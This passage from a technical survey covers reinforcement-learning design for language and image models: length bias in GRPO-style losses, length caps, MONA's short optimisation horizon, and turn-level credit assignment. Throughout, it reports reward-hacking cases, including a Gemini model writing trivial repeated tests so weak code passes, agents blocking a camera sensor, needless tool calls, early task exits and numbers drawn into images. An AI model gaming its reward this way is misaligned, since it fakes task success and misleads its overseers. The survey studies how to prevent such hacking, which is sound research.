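GSPO, like GRPO, scales its update by $1/T$, where $T$ is the answer length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that GSPO's clipping makes the resulting bias worse. Under GRPO, right and wrong answers contribute roughly equally, so their opposite effects on length largely cancel. GSPO clips far more text out of the update, and because its lower clipping limit is usually the tighter one, it removes more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

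GRPO made the answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, longer, while GSPO made them steadily shorter. The two training runs differed only in the loss. Adding a set of harder math problems to the training data made GSPO's answers grow longer instead.

Their method, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. The table compares it with GSPO on two text-only models.

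| Model | Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 11.8 | 11.2 | 2,611 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LUSPO | 14.7 | 13.9 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 76.7 | 59.2 | 6,757 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | LUSPO | 83.6 | 76.3 | 11,014 |

Dr. GRPO and LUSPO both remove the division by response length, yet Dr. GRPO made answers shorter and LUSPO made them longer. Both results fit the explanation that dividing by length lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, since its overall effect then depends on which kind dominates the update.

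Liu, Yin and colleagues treat longer answers as a sign of greater ability. Accuracy rose with length in the text-only runs, so the extra text was not just padding. The image model's results support this view less strongly. GSPO averaged 43.6% on six benchmarks both when its answers collapsed in length and when the harder problems prevented the collapse. LUSPO scored about two points higher in both cases. The training data differed between the two cases, but short answers alone do not seem to explain GSPO's lower accuracy.

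### Between tokens and whole answers

Other researchers have tried to combine the two kinds of ratio. Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, use a weighted average:

$$m_t = w_t\,\rho_t + (1-w_t)\,s$$

Their method, DHPO, clips $\rho_t$ and $s$ within separate limits before combining them. The weight $w_t$ is either 0.5 everywhere or larger where the model is less sure of the next token. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ESPO* that GSPO wastes too many valid answers by clipping them. Their method groups an answer's tokens by entropy, even if they are far apart in the text, and gives each group its own ratio. Higher-entropy groups have wider clipping limits.

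Both teams also tested methods that handle token ratios differently. GMPO keeps the token ratios but combines them with a geometric mean, as *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains. CISPO caps the size of each ratio but still lets every token contribute to the update. The table shows a small model's average accuracy on Min and colleagues' seven benchmarks and a large model's average accuracy on Sheng and colleagues' four.

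| Method | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.7 | not tested |
| DAPO | not tested | 33.2 |
| GSPO | 39.3 | 33.4 |
| GMPO | 42.3 | 32.7 |
| CISPO | 43.8 | 41.1 |
| DHPO, entropy-based weights | 44.3 | not tested |
| ESPO | not tested | 42.5 |

The hybrids did best, but CISPO came close while using only token ratios. Switching from token ratios to whole-answer ratios made almost no difference in either column. Keeping every token in the update appears to have helped more than the choice of unit, although these methods also differ in other ways.

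*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) cuts answers into segments at entropy peaks and gives each segment its own ratio and clipping. Training Qwen3-1.7B with this method gave the highest or joint highest accuracy on five of six math benchmarks. Answers grew from about 650 tokens to over 1,100 with HISPO, but mostly stayed between 600 and 1,000 with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. At one point, nearly 20% of HISPO's answers reached the length cap.

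HISPO keeps the length bias, so removing that bias cannot explain this growth in answer length. Its segment weights add up to 1 for every answer, so tokens in a long answer still count for less on average. HISPO also gives more weight to segments where the model is uncertain, which may encourage exploratory text. Lai-Dang and Shin describe the link between their method and longer answers as a correlation, and they did not test what made the answers longer.

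### From drift to reward hacking

Longer answers can come from reward hacking, in which the unwanted behaviour earns a higher reward, or from an optimiser bias, which changes what a model does without raising its reward. Liu, Yin and colleagues similarly distinguish changes in length driven by the reward from those driven by the loss. A change driven by the reward can also be legitimate, as when hard problems need more working.

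One way to tell whether extra length comes from the loss or the reward is to change the averaging and keep the reward function fixed. If answers get shorter and earn the same reward, the extra length came from the loss, as did much of the late growth in length under GRPO in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment. If longer answers to the same question score higher without being better, the reward function has a flaw. *λ-GRPO* (2025), which is unrelated to Sullivan and Koller's method of the same name, cites earlier evidence that much of the reward gained in preference training came from longer answers rather than better ones.

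A bias in the loss towards long answers can also lead a model to exploit a flaw in the reward, because it changes what the model samples and so which exploits training can reinforce. Suppose a faulty checker accepts any answer that mentions the right number anywhere. A wrong answer of 100 tokens might mention 3 numbers besides its final answer, and one of 1,000 tokens might mention 30. If each of these numbers has a 1% chance of being the right one, the short answer passes by luck 3% of the time and the long one 26% of the time.

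The lucky answers get a positive advantage, so the model learns to list more numbers. Correcting the averaging at that point would not remove the incentive, because lists now earn more reward. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar sequence with process rewards, where wrong answers were long and repetitive well before any of them passed the check.

If long answers cannot trigger a flaw in the checker, the drift wastes computing power but earns the model no undeserved reward. The experiments with Dr. GRPO, DAPO and LUSPO measured length and accuracy but did not test whether length drift turned into reward hacking. A gap between reward and accuracy would not be enough to show that it had. Yu and colleagues often found little correlation between the final training reward and accuracy on new problems, but they attribute this to overfitting, which can happen even with a perfect checker.

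### Stop tokens and length caps

The end-of-sequence token is an action, so training can make it more or less likely. If the chance of stopping is 0.1% at every token, answers average 1,000 tokens, and a drop to 0.05% doubles the average. By contrast, the designer sets the length cap. A model that acts on its surroundings may have other ways to delay the end of the episode, such as tampering with the sensor that triggers it.

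An answer that reaches the length cap has no final result to check, so the designer must decide what reward to give it. Scoring it as wrong is simple and discourages endless answers. But it also penalises every token in a sound solution that needed more tokens to finish, and Yu and colleagues regard this penalty as noise in the reward.

Yu and colleagues first tried leaving answers cut off at the length cap out of the loss, which made training more stable. However, a model that has made a mistake then gets a negative advantage if it finishes but no penalty if it keeps writing until the cap, so on average the update favours continuing. They report accuracy and entropy for this change, which do not show whether their model learned to keep writing after a mistake.

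They then added a penalty that grows as an answer nears the cap:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T \le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-T}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} < T \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{if } T > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

With a cap $L_{\max}$ of 20,480 tokens and a penalty zone $L_{\text{cache}}$ of 4,096, the penalty begins after 16,384 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Before the penalty, right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, so a right answer that finishes exactly at the cap scores 0, which is still more than any wrong answer scores. Because the penalty applies only near the cap, it does not discourage padding in an answer of 5,000 tokens.

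Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time to GRPO training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Change added | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Leave cut-off answers out of the loss | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| Graded length penalty | 41 |
| Pool tokens in the loss | 42 |
| Skip questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

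The two changes to how training handles overlong answers account for 9 of the 20 points, compared with 1 for pooling tokens in the average. Each figure depends on the changes made before it, so adding them in a different order could produce different figures. Pooling tokens might have helped more, for instance, if the length penalty had not already discouraged some of the worst long answers.

A length penalty does not guarantee short answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues used a milder penalty in their LUSPO experiments. It reached only 0.3 at the length cap, and LUSPO's answers still became about 1.5 times as long as GSPO's.

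### A true end or a time limit

The same problem arises in robotics and games. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes time limits that are part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes, from those that exist only to make training convenient, when the task would otherwise continue.

If the time limit is part of the task, the best action can depend on the time left, so the state has to include it. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which an agent can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but loses 1 at every remaining step. In a five-step episode, jumping at once earns 1 − 4 = −3, while jumping on the last step earns 1. An agent that cannot tell the time cannot learn to wait for the last step, and its best option is never to jump.

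If the limit is only for convenience, the return should include the rewards that would have come later. A learner with a value function can estimate them. Its target for the value of a state is

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true end} \\ r + \gamma \hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\hat V$ is the estimated value. Treating a time limit as a true end teaches the agent that nothing after it matters.

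Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the agent's input included the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but made it fall. This is the best strategy if the episode ends there, but a failure if the robot is supposed to keep going. When the researchers used the estimated value at the time limit, the robot trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps. In another run, with $\gamma = 1$ and no time information, the robot stood still and collected a small bonus for staying upright. A language model can similarly collect positive step scores by padding.

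Scoring a language model's cut-off answer as wrong treats the length cap as the true end of the episode. This is reasonable if users will face the same cap, since an answer that does not fit is useless to them. If the cap never changes, the model can in principle learn how much room is left, because the state contains every token so far. If users will allow longer answers, the cap is only a convenience for training, and penalising unfinished answers teaches the model to rush unnecessarily.

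PPO could then use its value function at the cap. If the value function estimates a 0.6 chance that the unfinished answer would have been right, the return is 0.6 instead of 0. But the estimate becomes part of the proxy reward, and a model could learn to write promising openings that never reach a result. GRPO has no value function, and the closest simple substitute is to leave cut-off answers out of the loss. This discards the answer instead of estimating how it would have ended, so a model can still avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by running past the cap.

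Image diffusion avoids these problems because the number of denoising steps is fixed, so the model does not control when the episode ends. It cannot gain reward by adding steps, and it never reaches a step limit with an image half finished. Dividing the loss by the number of steps does not change the relative weight of different images, because every image has the same number. The state in Black and colleagues' setup includes the step number, so the model also receives the information about remaining time that some of Pardo and colleagues' agents lacked. Clipping can still distort training in image models, but not by changing episode length.

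## How far credit travels across turns

An agent that uses tools acts many times within one episode, and an early action can affect the score of a later one. The designer sets the optimisation horizon by choosing whether training credits the early action with that later score.

### Hacks in one step and hacks in several

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) divides reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, a model gets a high reward for one undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high return.

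A step ends wherever a reward arrives or the environment replies with something the model can respond to. A chatbot's answer with one score is a single step, however many tokens it has, so the "Thank you." that satisfied a process reward model was a single-step hack. The designer partly controls whether a hack is single-step or multi-step. Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then the program itself, and easy tests help weak code pass. This is a multi-step hack if the tests and the code are separate steps, but a single-step hack if the model submits both in one response and gets one score.

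At each step $t$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots]$. Myopic training maximises only $r_t$, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$ with a whole step as the action. On its own, this gives an agent no reason to prepare for later steps. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, therefore adds a second reward. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

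$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to give this approval without observing what the action leads to. Foresight then comes from the overseer's expectations and not from the agent's experience of what paid off later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this changes the agent's incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could increase its objective by controlling that quantity directly. In a causal diagram, this requires a path of arrows from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective. Under ordinary training, each action affects all later states and every later reward counts, so the agent has a control incentive over all states and rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has one only over the state its action produces,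 its immediate reward and its approval. Its action still affects later states, but its objective does not include the rewards in those states.

Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look promising to the overseer. The theorem also covers only the incentives that this training creates, so a model that had learned a multi-step hack elsewhere might still use it.

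### Writing tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with Gemini 1.5 Flash on short Python problems, using 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each episode had two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. It then wrote code, given the problem and its own tests.

A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash scored the tests. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The score did not depend on how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of one correct test could get the maximum score. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

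Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with ten random seeds each. In ordinary training, the reward for the code also counted toward the tests written before it. MONA split each episode into two one-step episodes, so the tests received only their own score, which served as the approval.

By about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking the reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its code then returned the input unchanged, which passed every test and was eight characters shorter than sorting the list. The MONA agent sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary agent usually repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant.

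Signs of the hack appeared earlier, after 300 to 400 steps. On a problem that asked for code to capitalise the first and last letter of each word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. By the end of training, the ordinary agent had the higher training reward but did badly on the held-out tests, and the MONA agent wrote much better code.

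This comparison isolates the effect of the optimisation horizon well, because both methods used the same model, problems, rewards and steps. Both agents also tried the multi-step hack during training, so MONA did not avoid it just by never coming across it.

However, the starting point was artificial, because the model was prompted to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. Without that instruction, the model still learned the hack under ordinary training, while under MONA it avoided the hack but learned nothing new. MONA removed the pressure to write easy tests, but the test score did not reward coverage, so the MONA agent's more varied tests probably reflect the starting model's habits.

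In another two-step experiment, on simulated loan decisions, ordinary training learned to use information that the designers had ruled out, and MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer horizons with a puzzle in which an agent on a 4 × 4 grid pushes boxes into a hole and earns a reward of 1 for each. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to earn that reward only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the total, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the hack earns at least 1.5, while the intended solution earns less than 1.

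The agent learned by value iteration, which works backwards from a value of zero:

$$V_t(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r_t(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Each repetition lets the agent plan one step further ahead. One repetition gives MONA, and 50 give ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers based the approval on how valuable each state would be to an agent that solves the puzzle as intended. In some runs, they added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

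With accurate approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, agents blocked the camera more often, even though the approval stayed the same. Noisier approval made agents with short horizons more likely to fail at the task. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for the agent to succeed but too short for it to learn the hack.

Agents trained without MONA's approval needed a longer horizon to solve the puzzle at all, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. This shows that MONA's short horizon prevents the hack and that good approval makes the agent competent.

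In another version of the puzzle, the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, so the hack took more steps and agents could have a longer horizon without learning it. The longest safe horizon therefore depends on how many steps the hack takes, which designers usually do not know in advance.

Shortening an agent's horizon does not always reduce its performance or make it safer. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a three-step problem in which an agent that plans one step ahead earns 91, while one that plans two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short horizon can still carry out a multi-step hack if the preparatory steps happen to be rewarded on their own.

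In a version of the puzzle that used a neural network trained with PPO, the researchers started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and learned the intended solution in about as many steps as MONA training took from scratch. MONA's effect here cannot come only from steering exploration away from the hack, because the agent already used the hack when training began.

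### Approval based on outcomes

One way to automate approval is to have a frozen model finish the episode after each action and use the final reward as the approval. The agent cannot coordinate with its future self, because the frozen model never learns. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, multi-step hacking returned.

The agent could still choose actions that led the frozen model to a high reward. In the test-writing task, this kind of approval would rise whenever easy tests helped a frozen programmer pass. The approval arrives immediately, but its size depends on what happens later, so it restores the incentive that the short horizon removed. Step labels that come from completing a solution several times have the same weakness, as do some rewards for half-finished images.

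Another theorem in the paper implies that approval can completely cancel the effect of the short horizon. If the approval equals the return that the best possible policy would go on to earn, a one-step agent learns that policy, which may be the hack when the reward is flawed. In the grid puzzle, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a corrected reward that penalised the second box. If they had calculated it accurately from the flawed reward, even a one-step agent would have learned to block the camera.

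They recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing what follows. A stricter rule approves only actions that would help the overseer finish the task alone. This is safer, but it rules out plans that the overseer could judge but not carry out. The overseer could instead rely on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. That allows more ambitious plans, but the market may correctly predict a high reward without revealing that it would come from a hack.

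### The costs of a short horizon

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the test-writing task, the model's code could check for each test input and return the expected answer without solving the problem. This hack requires no preparation in the first step, so limiting the horizon to one step does not remove the incentive for it.

MONA also misses good plans that the overseer does not understand. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th, that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer with their judgement would have disapproved of it. MONA can still do better than imitation. If the approval comes from an expert's value function, the resulting policy gets at least as much reward as the expert on average, though ordinary training can usually get more.

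Step size also matters because, within a step, the agent can still learn any strategy that raises the reward. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge well. A turn of dialogue or a single web request may be suitable for a weak agent. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a highly capable agent may need much smaller steps, and that nobody knows how small. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems and preferred better monitoring.

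### Incentives across episode boundaries

Cutting an episode into pieces stops training from using the connection between early actions and later rewards, but the early actions still affect those rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) studies a related problem in learning systems that change their own future data, as a recommender can by driving away some of its users.

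"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually does so. A myopic algorithm can hide an incentive that is still present.

MONA hides the incentive to write easy tests but does not remove it, because easy tests still lead to higher code rewards. Any selection based on total reward could reveal it again. For example, if developers trained 20 MONA agents and kept the one with the highest total, they would favour an agent that happened to write easy tests.

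Krueger and colleagues also point out that a learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive by chance, or because it has too little capacity or training. They therefore used environments simple enough that they could be confident a learner would pursue any revealed incentive.

In an inconclusive experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford the higher bid in half of them. Ordinary training over the whole series rewarded them for taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Judged by this experiment alone, the long horizon would have looked as safe as the short one, but the researchers suspect problems with the learning set-up.

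The same caution applies to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). Using results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, rather than a new training run, Heath confirmed that PPO agents hacked the camera puzzle 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. The agents behaved as intended 7.7% of the time under ordinary training and 99.9% of the time under MONA.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One model predicted the chance of intended behaviour, another the chance of a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never hacked, but it solved the puzzle as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. An agent that rarely solves the puzzle has also had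 little chance to learn the hack, so it is still unknown whether learned approval would prevent hacking with full training.

### Finer credit over the full episode

Many methods for training agents treat each turn as an action, but this does not shorten the horizon. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split an episode's final reward $R$, measured against its average, into three parts:

$$R - \mathbb{E}[R] = \underbrace{R - Q(s,a)}_{\text{later events}} + \underbrace{Q(s,a) - V(s)}_{\text{this turn}} + \underbrace{V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R]}_{\text{earlier turns}}$$

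Here $V(s)$ is the expected final reward before the turn, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward after the model has chosen its response. GRPO credits every turn with the whole sum. Turn-level methods try to isolate the middle term, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, to remove the noise from the other two. But this term still measures how the turn changes the expected reward at the end of the episode.

Suppose the model in the test-writing task writes easy tests half the time and varied tests the other half. Both kinds score 0.1 after weighting. The code then passes all the easy tests but only 70% of the varied ones. Leaving out the charge for code length, the tests would have these returns:

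| Credit for the tests | Return of easy tests | Return of varied tests | Advantage of easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 1.1 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Turn by turn, full horizon | 1.1 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Turn by turn, one-step horizon | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The code that follows the easy tests also gets an advantage of +0.15 with whole-episode credit, but 0 with turn-level credit and an accurate value function. The value function already predicts a full pass after easy tests, so all the credit goes to the step that made the hack possible. Finer credit could therefore help a model learn a multi-step hack faster, while a one-step horizon removes the incentive for such a hack.

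*VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to use PPO with agents. One version copies the episode's final reward to the end of every response, then calculates advantages within each response separately. This cuts the episode at the same places as MONA but keeps the full horizon, because the copied reward depends on everything that happens later. Another version estimates a value for every token and passes credit back through all the responses. Turn-PPO estimates one value and one advantage per response, and applies the importance ratio and clipping to the whole response.

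VETTA combines credit for turns and tokens. Token $j$ in turn $k$ gets the advantage

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar{A}_k^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

where $\bar{A}_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in that turn. The turn's own advantage sets the overall level, and the second term only shifts credit between tokens. With the settings that Chen and colleagues used, the one-step advantage ten turns later has about 36% of the weight of the current one. Credit fades with distance, but there is no point after which later rewards stop counting.

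*SeeUPO* depends even more directly on the full horizon. This training method by Hu and colleagues treats each turn as a separate agent, with one reward for the whole task. It updates the last turn first and works backwards, so each turn adapts to the improved turns after it. They prove that this converges to the best policy for the shared reward. In the test-writing task, the code-writing turn would be trained first, and the test-writing turn would then learn which tests that code passes most easily. If the policy with the highest shared reward exploits a flaw over several turns, the proof implies that training will converge to that exploit.

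RTPO also works backwards. It returns to the start of a turn, samples several responses, runs each to the end of the task and compares the final rewards. The responses all start from the same state, so earlier turns cannot explain the differences in reward. Returning to that state requires restoring the environment itself, and Zhang notes that feeding the same transcript back to the model does not restore it. RTPO also resembles the rollouts that brought hacking back in the loan task, since both base an action's credit on an observed outcome.

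### Credit that extra turns cannot inflate

An agent rewarded at each turn may collect more reward by taking more turns, which is the same risk that comes with summing step scores. Two recent methods limit this risk by making the credits cancel, much as potential-based shaping does.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, give action $t$ the credit

$$A_t^{*} = r_t + \tilde V(x_{t+1}) - \tilde V(x_t)$$

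where $\tilde V$ estimates the return still to come. They fix its starting value at the episode's baseline and its final value at zero, so the credits always add up to the advantage of the whole episode. Suppose the baseline is 0.4, the estimate goes to 0.7 after the first action and 0.5 after the second, and the third action earns a final reward of 1. The credits are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6, or 1 − 0.4. A wrong estimate moves credit between actions but cannot change the total.

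The method, called FACTOR, then divides each action's credit among its tokens without changing the average credit per token. It also averages the loss within each action before combining actions. Without this step, an action with six tokens and a credit of 0.6 would contribute 3.6 to the loss, more than the 3.0 from an action with three tokens and a credit of 1.0. This imbalance is the turn-level form of the length effects in GRPO.

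Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score the progress of search agents. After each tool call, a frozen model calculates how likely the correct answer is, given everything in the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the remaining gap after $k$ calls, which is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

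If the gap falls from 4 to 2, stays at 2 and then drops to 1, the three calls get 0.69, 0 and 0.69. The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so a redundant search adds nothing to it.

The version used in training weakens this protection. A search may find only a link whose value becomes clear when the agent opens it, so TRACE averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, giving later ones less weight. In the example, the useless middle call gets about 0.31 because a useful call follows it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up exact cancellation to credit delayed effects. An agent might also raise the score by listing possible answers in its search queries, because the queries are part of the transcript.

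TRACE uses a look-ahead of only three calls for this progress credit, but it also gives every call the advantage from the final answer, with five times the weight, so the optimisation horizon is still the whole episode. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 30.0% without the progress credit, 35.6% with moderate look-ahead and 28.9% with the longest. These results come from single runs and measure accuracy, not hacking.

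The other turn-level methods also have results for task success but not for exploits:

| Method | Reported result |
|---|---|
| VETTA | 95.5% success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks |
| SeeUPO | 53.1% average on two tool-use benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for PPO |
| RTPO | 10.8% better than turn-level baselines |
| FACTOR | 2.2 to 4.2 points better than a matched baseline on three benchmarks |

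A higher success rate makes wasteful or deceptive behaviour less likely if the success check is reliable. But if training and evaluation use the same flawed check, a hack would count as a success.

### Needless tool calls and early exits

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an exploit that was observed directly. It trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with tools. One reward counted how many of the necessary tool calls the agent made but did not penalise unnecessary ones. The agent averaged 18.33 calls per question, when 3.15 were enough on average. Half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. It made 98% of the necessary calls, but in 97% of episodes it used up its call budget without answering. Adding a term for precision, the share of calls that were necessary, brought the number of calls to within 0.1 of the average needed. This fix changed what the reward measured,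 and the result is not evidence about the effect of the horizon.

*OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to judge long answers using search tools, comes closer to testing when to reward tool use. Its normal version rewards tool use only if the final judgement is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded even if the judgement was wrong, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded. This is some evidence that the placement of rewards affects which shortcuts a model exploits.

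*MUA-RL* (2025) argues for rewarding only complete success, so that an agent earns nothing merely for formatting tool calls correctly. But agents can exploit final rewards too. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents learned to navigate an app's screens, with most of the reward depending on the last turn. In one run, the agent began choosing the "complete" action too early, and its outputs became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The researchers stopped this by making the available actions less varied, so the exploit also depended on which actions the agent could choose.

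*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a risk of rewarding good working habits. If a judge model rewards an agent for repeatedly fixing and retesting its code, the agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything. To discourage this, the method adds a penalty of −1 for repeated or empty commands and gives no positive reward for avoiding them. Extra actions therefore cannot earn anything from the added term, as with the Clip rule for reasoning steps.

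Lengthening the horizon does not necessarily change the exploits. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations with a simulated user. In both cases, the reward model's score kept rising while performance on MindEval, a separate benchmark, first improved and then declined. Some of the exploits were the same, such as asking several questions at once or presenting a question as a list of options. A model can do either in a single reply, so these look like single-step hacks, which changing the horizon probably would not remove.

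## Diffusion models: one action per output or one per denoising step

An image diffusion model uses a fixed number of denoising steps, but the designer must decide whether each step or the finished image counts as an action. For text, choosing between each token and the whole response often makes no difference, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. An image's probability is not the product of the step probabilities along one denoising path, because many paths can lead to the same image.

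### Two decision processes for one picture

Let $c$ be the prompt, $x_T$ the initial random noise and $x_0$ the finished image. Black and colleagues describe the following two decision processes.

| | Finished image as the action | Denoising step as the action |
|---|---|---|
| State | $c$ | $(c, t, x_t)$ |
| Action | $x_0$ | $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ | $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$ |
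| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ | $r(x_0, c)$ after the last step, otherwise 0 |

A policy-gradient method needs the probability of each action. The probability of a finished image adds up every path that could have produced it:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p(x_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; dx_{1:T}$$

Nobody can calculate this integral for a real image model. A single step is much easier. The model predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds random noise with a known standard deviation $\sigma_t$, so

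$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

For a one-pixel image with $\sigma_t = 0.1$, if the model predicts 0.50 and the sampler draws 0.60, the first term is −0.50. If an update then moves the prediction to 0.52, the first term for the same draw becomes −0.32. The importance ratio for that step is therefore exactly $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.2.

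When the finished image is the action, Black and colleagues use reward-weighted regression. This method generates a batch of images, then trains the model on them with the ordinary denoising loss, weighting each image in proportion to $e^{\beta r(x_0, c)}$. A larger $\beta$ gives high-reward images more influence relative to the rest. A simpler version keeps the best tenth of the images and weights them equally. Because the denoising loss comes from a bound on $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ rather than its exact value, the method maximises the expected reward only very roughly.

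Their other method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each step as an action and uses the exact step probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

One version makes a single update per batch. The other makes several, with importance ratios and clipping as in PPO.

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under mild continuity conditions, this is also the gradient of the expected reward when the finished image is the action. The proof is like the one for tokens and whole responses, except that it averages the reward over whole denoising paths.

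Training on the exact gradient for the finished image would give the same average update as DDPO, if that gradient could be calculated. Splitting generation into denoising steps makes the gradient practical to estimate, but does not change which images training makes more likely.

### Less hacking or less optimisation?

Black and colleagues compared the two methods on three rewards: small file size after JPEG compression, large file size, and the score of an aesthetics predictor. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached a higher reward on all three.

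DDPO and reward-weighted regression differ in much more than the action unit. DDPO collected 256 images per round and made one or four updates, while reward-weighted regression collected 10,000 and made 400. DDPO also compared each reward with the average for its prompt, so it trained the model to make below-average images less likely. Reward-weighted regression has no negative weights, so it can only train the model to imitate some images more than others.

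Black and colleagues tested one of these differences by collecting smaller batches more often for reward-weighted regression. Doing so helped up to a point and then made the results worse, and no setting matched DDPO. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that reward-weighted regression did not improve over time on a newer kind of image model, even when they updated the model that supplied its training images every 40 steps.

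Models trained with DDPO exploited their rewards. One trained to make files as large as possible eventually stopped drawing recognisable objects and produced noise, which JPEG compresses badly. Another reward used a vision-language model, which describes an image in words, to check images against prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The image model learned to write the number into the picture, as in one image with the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

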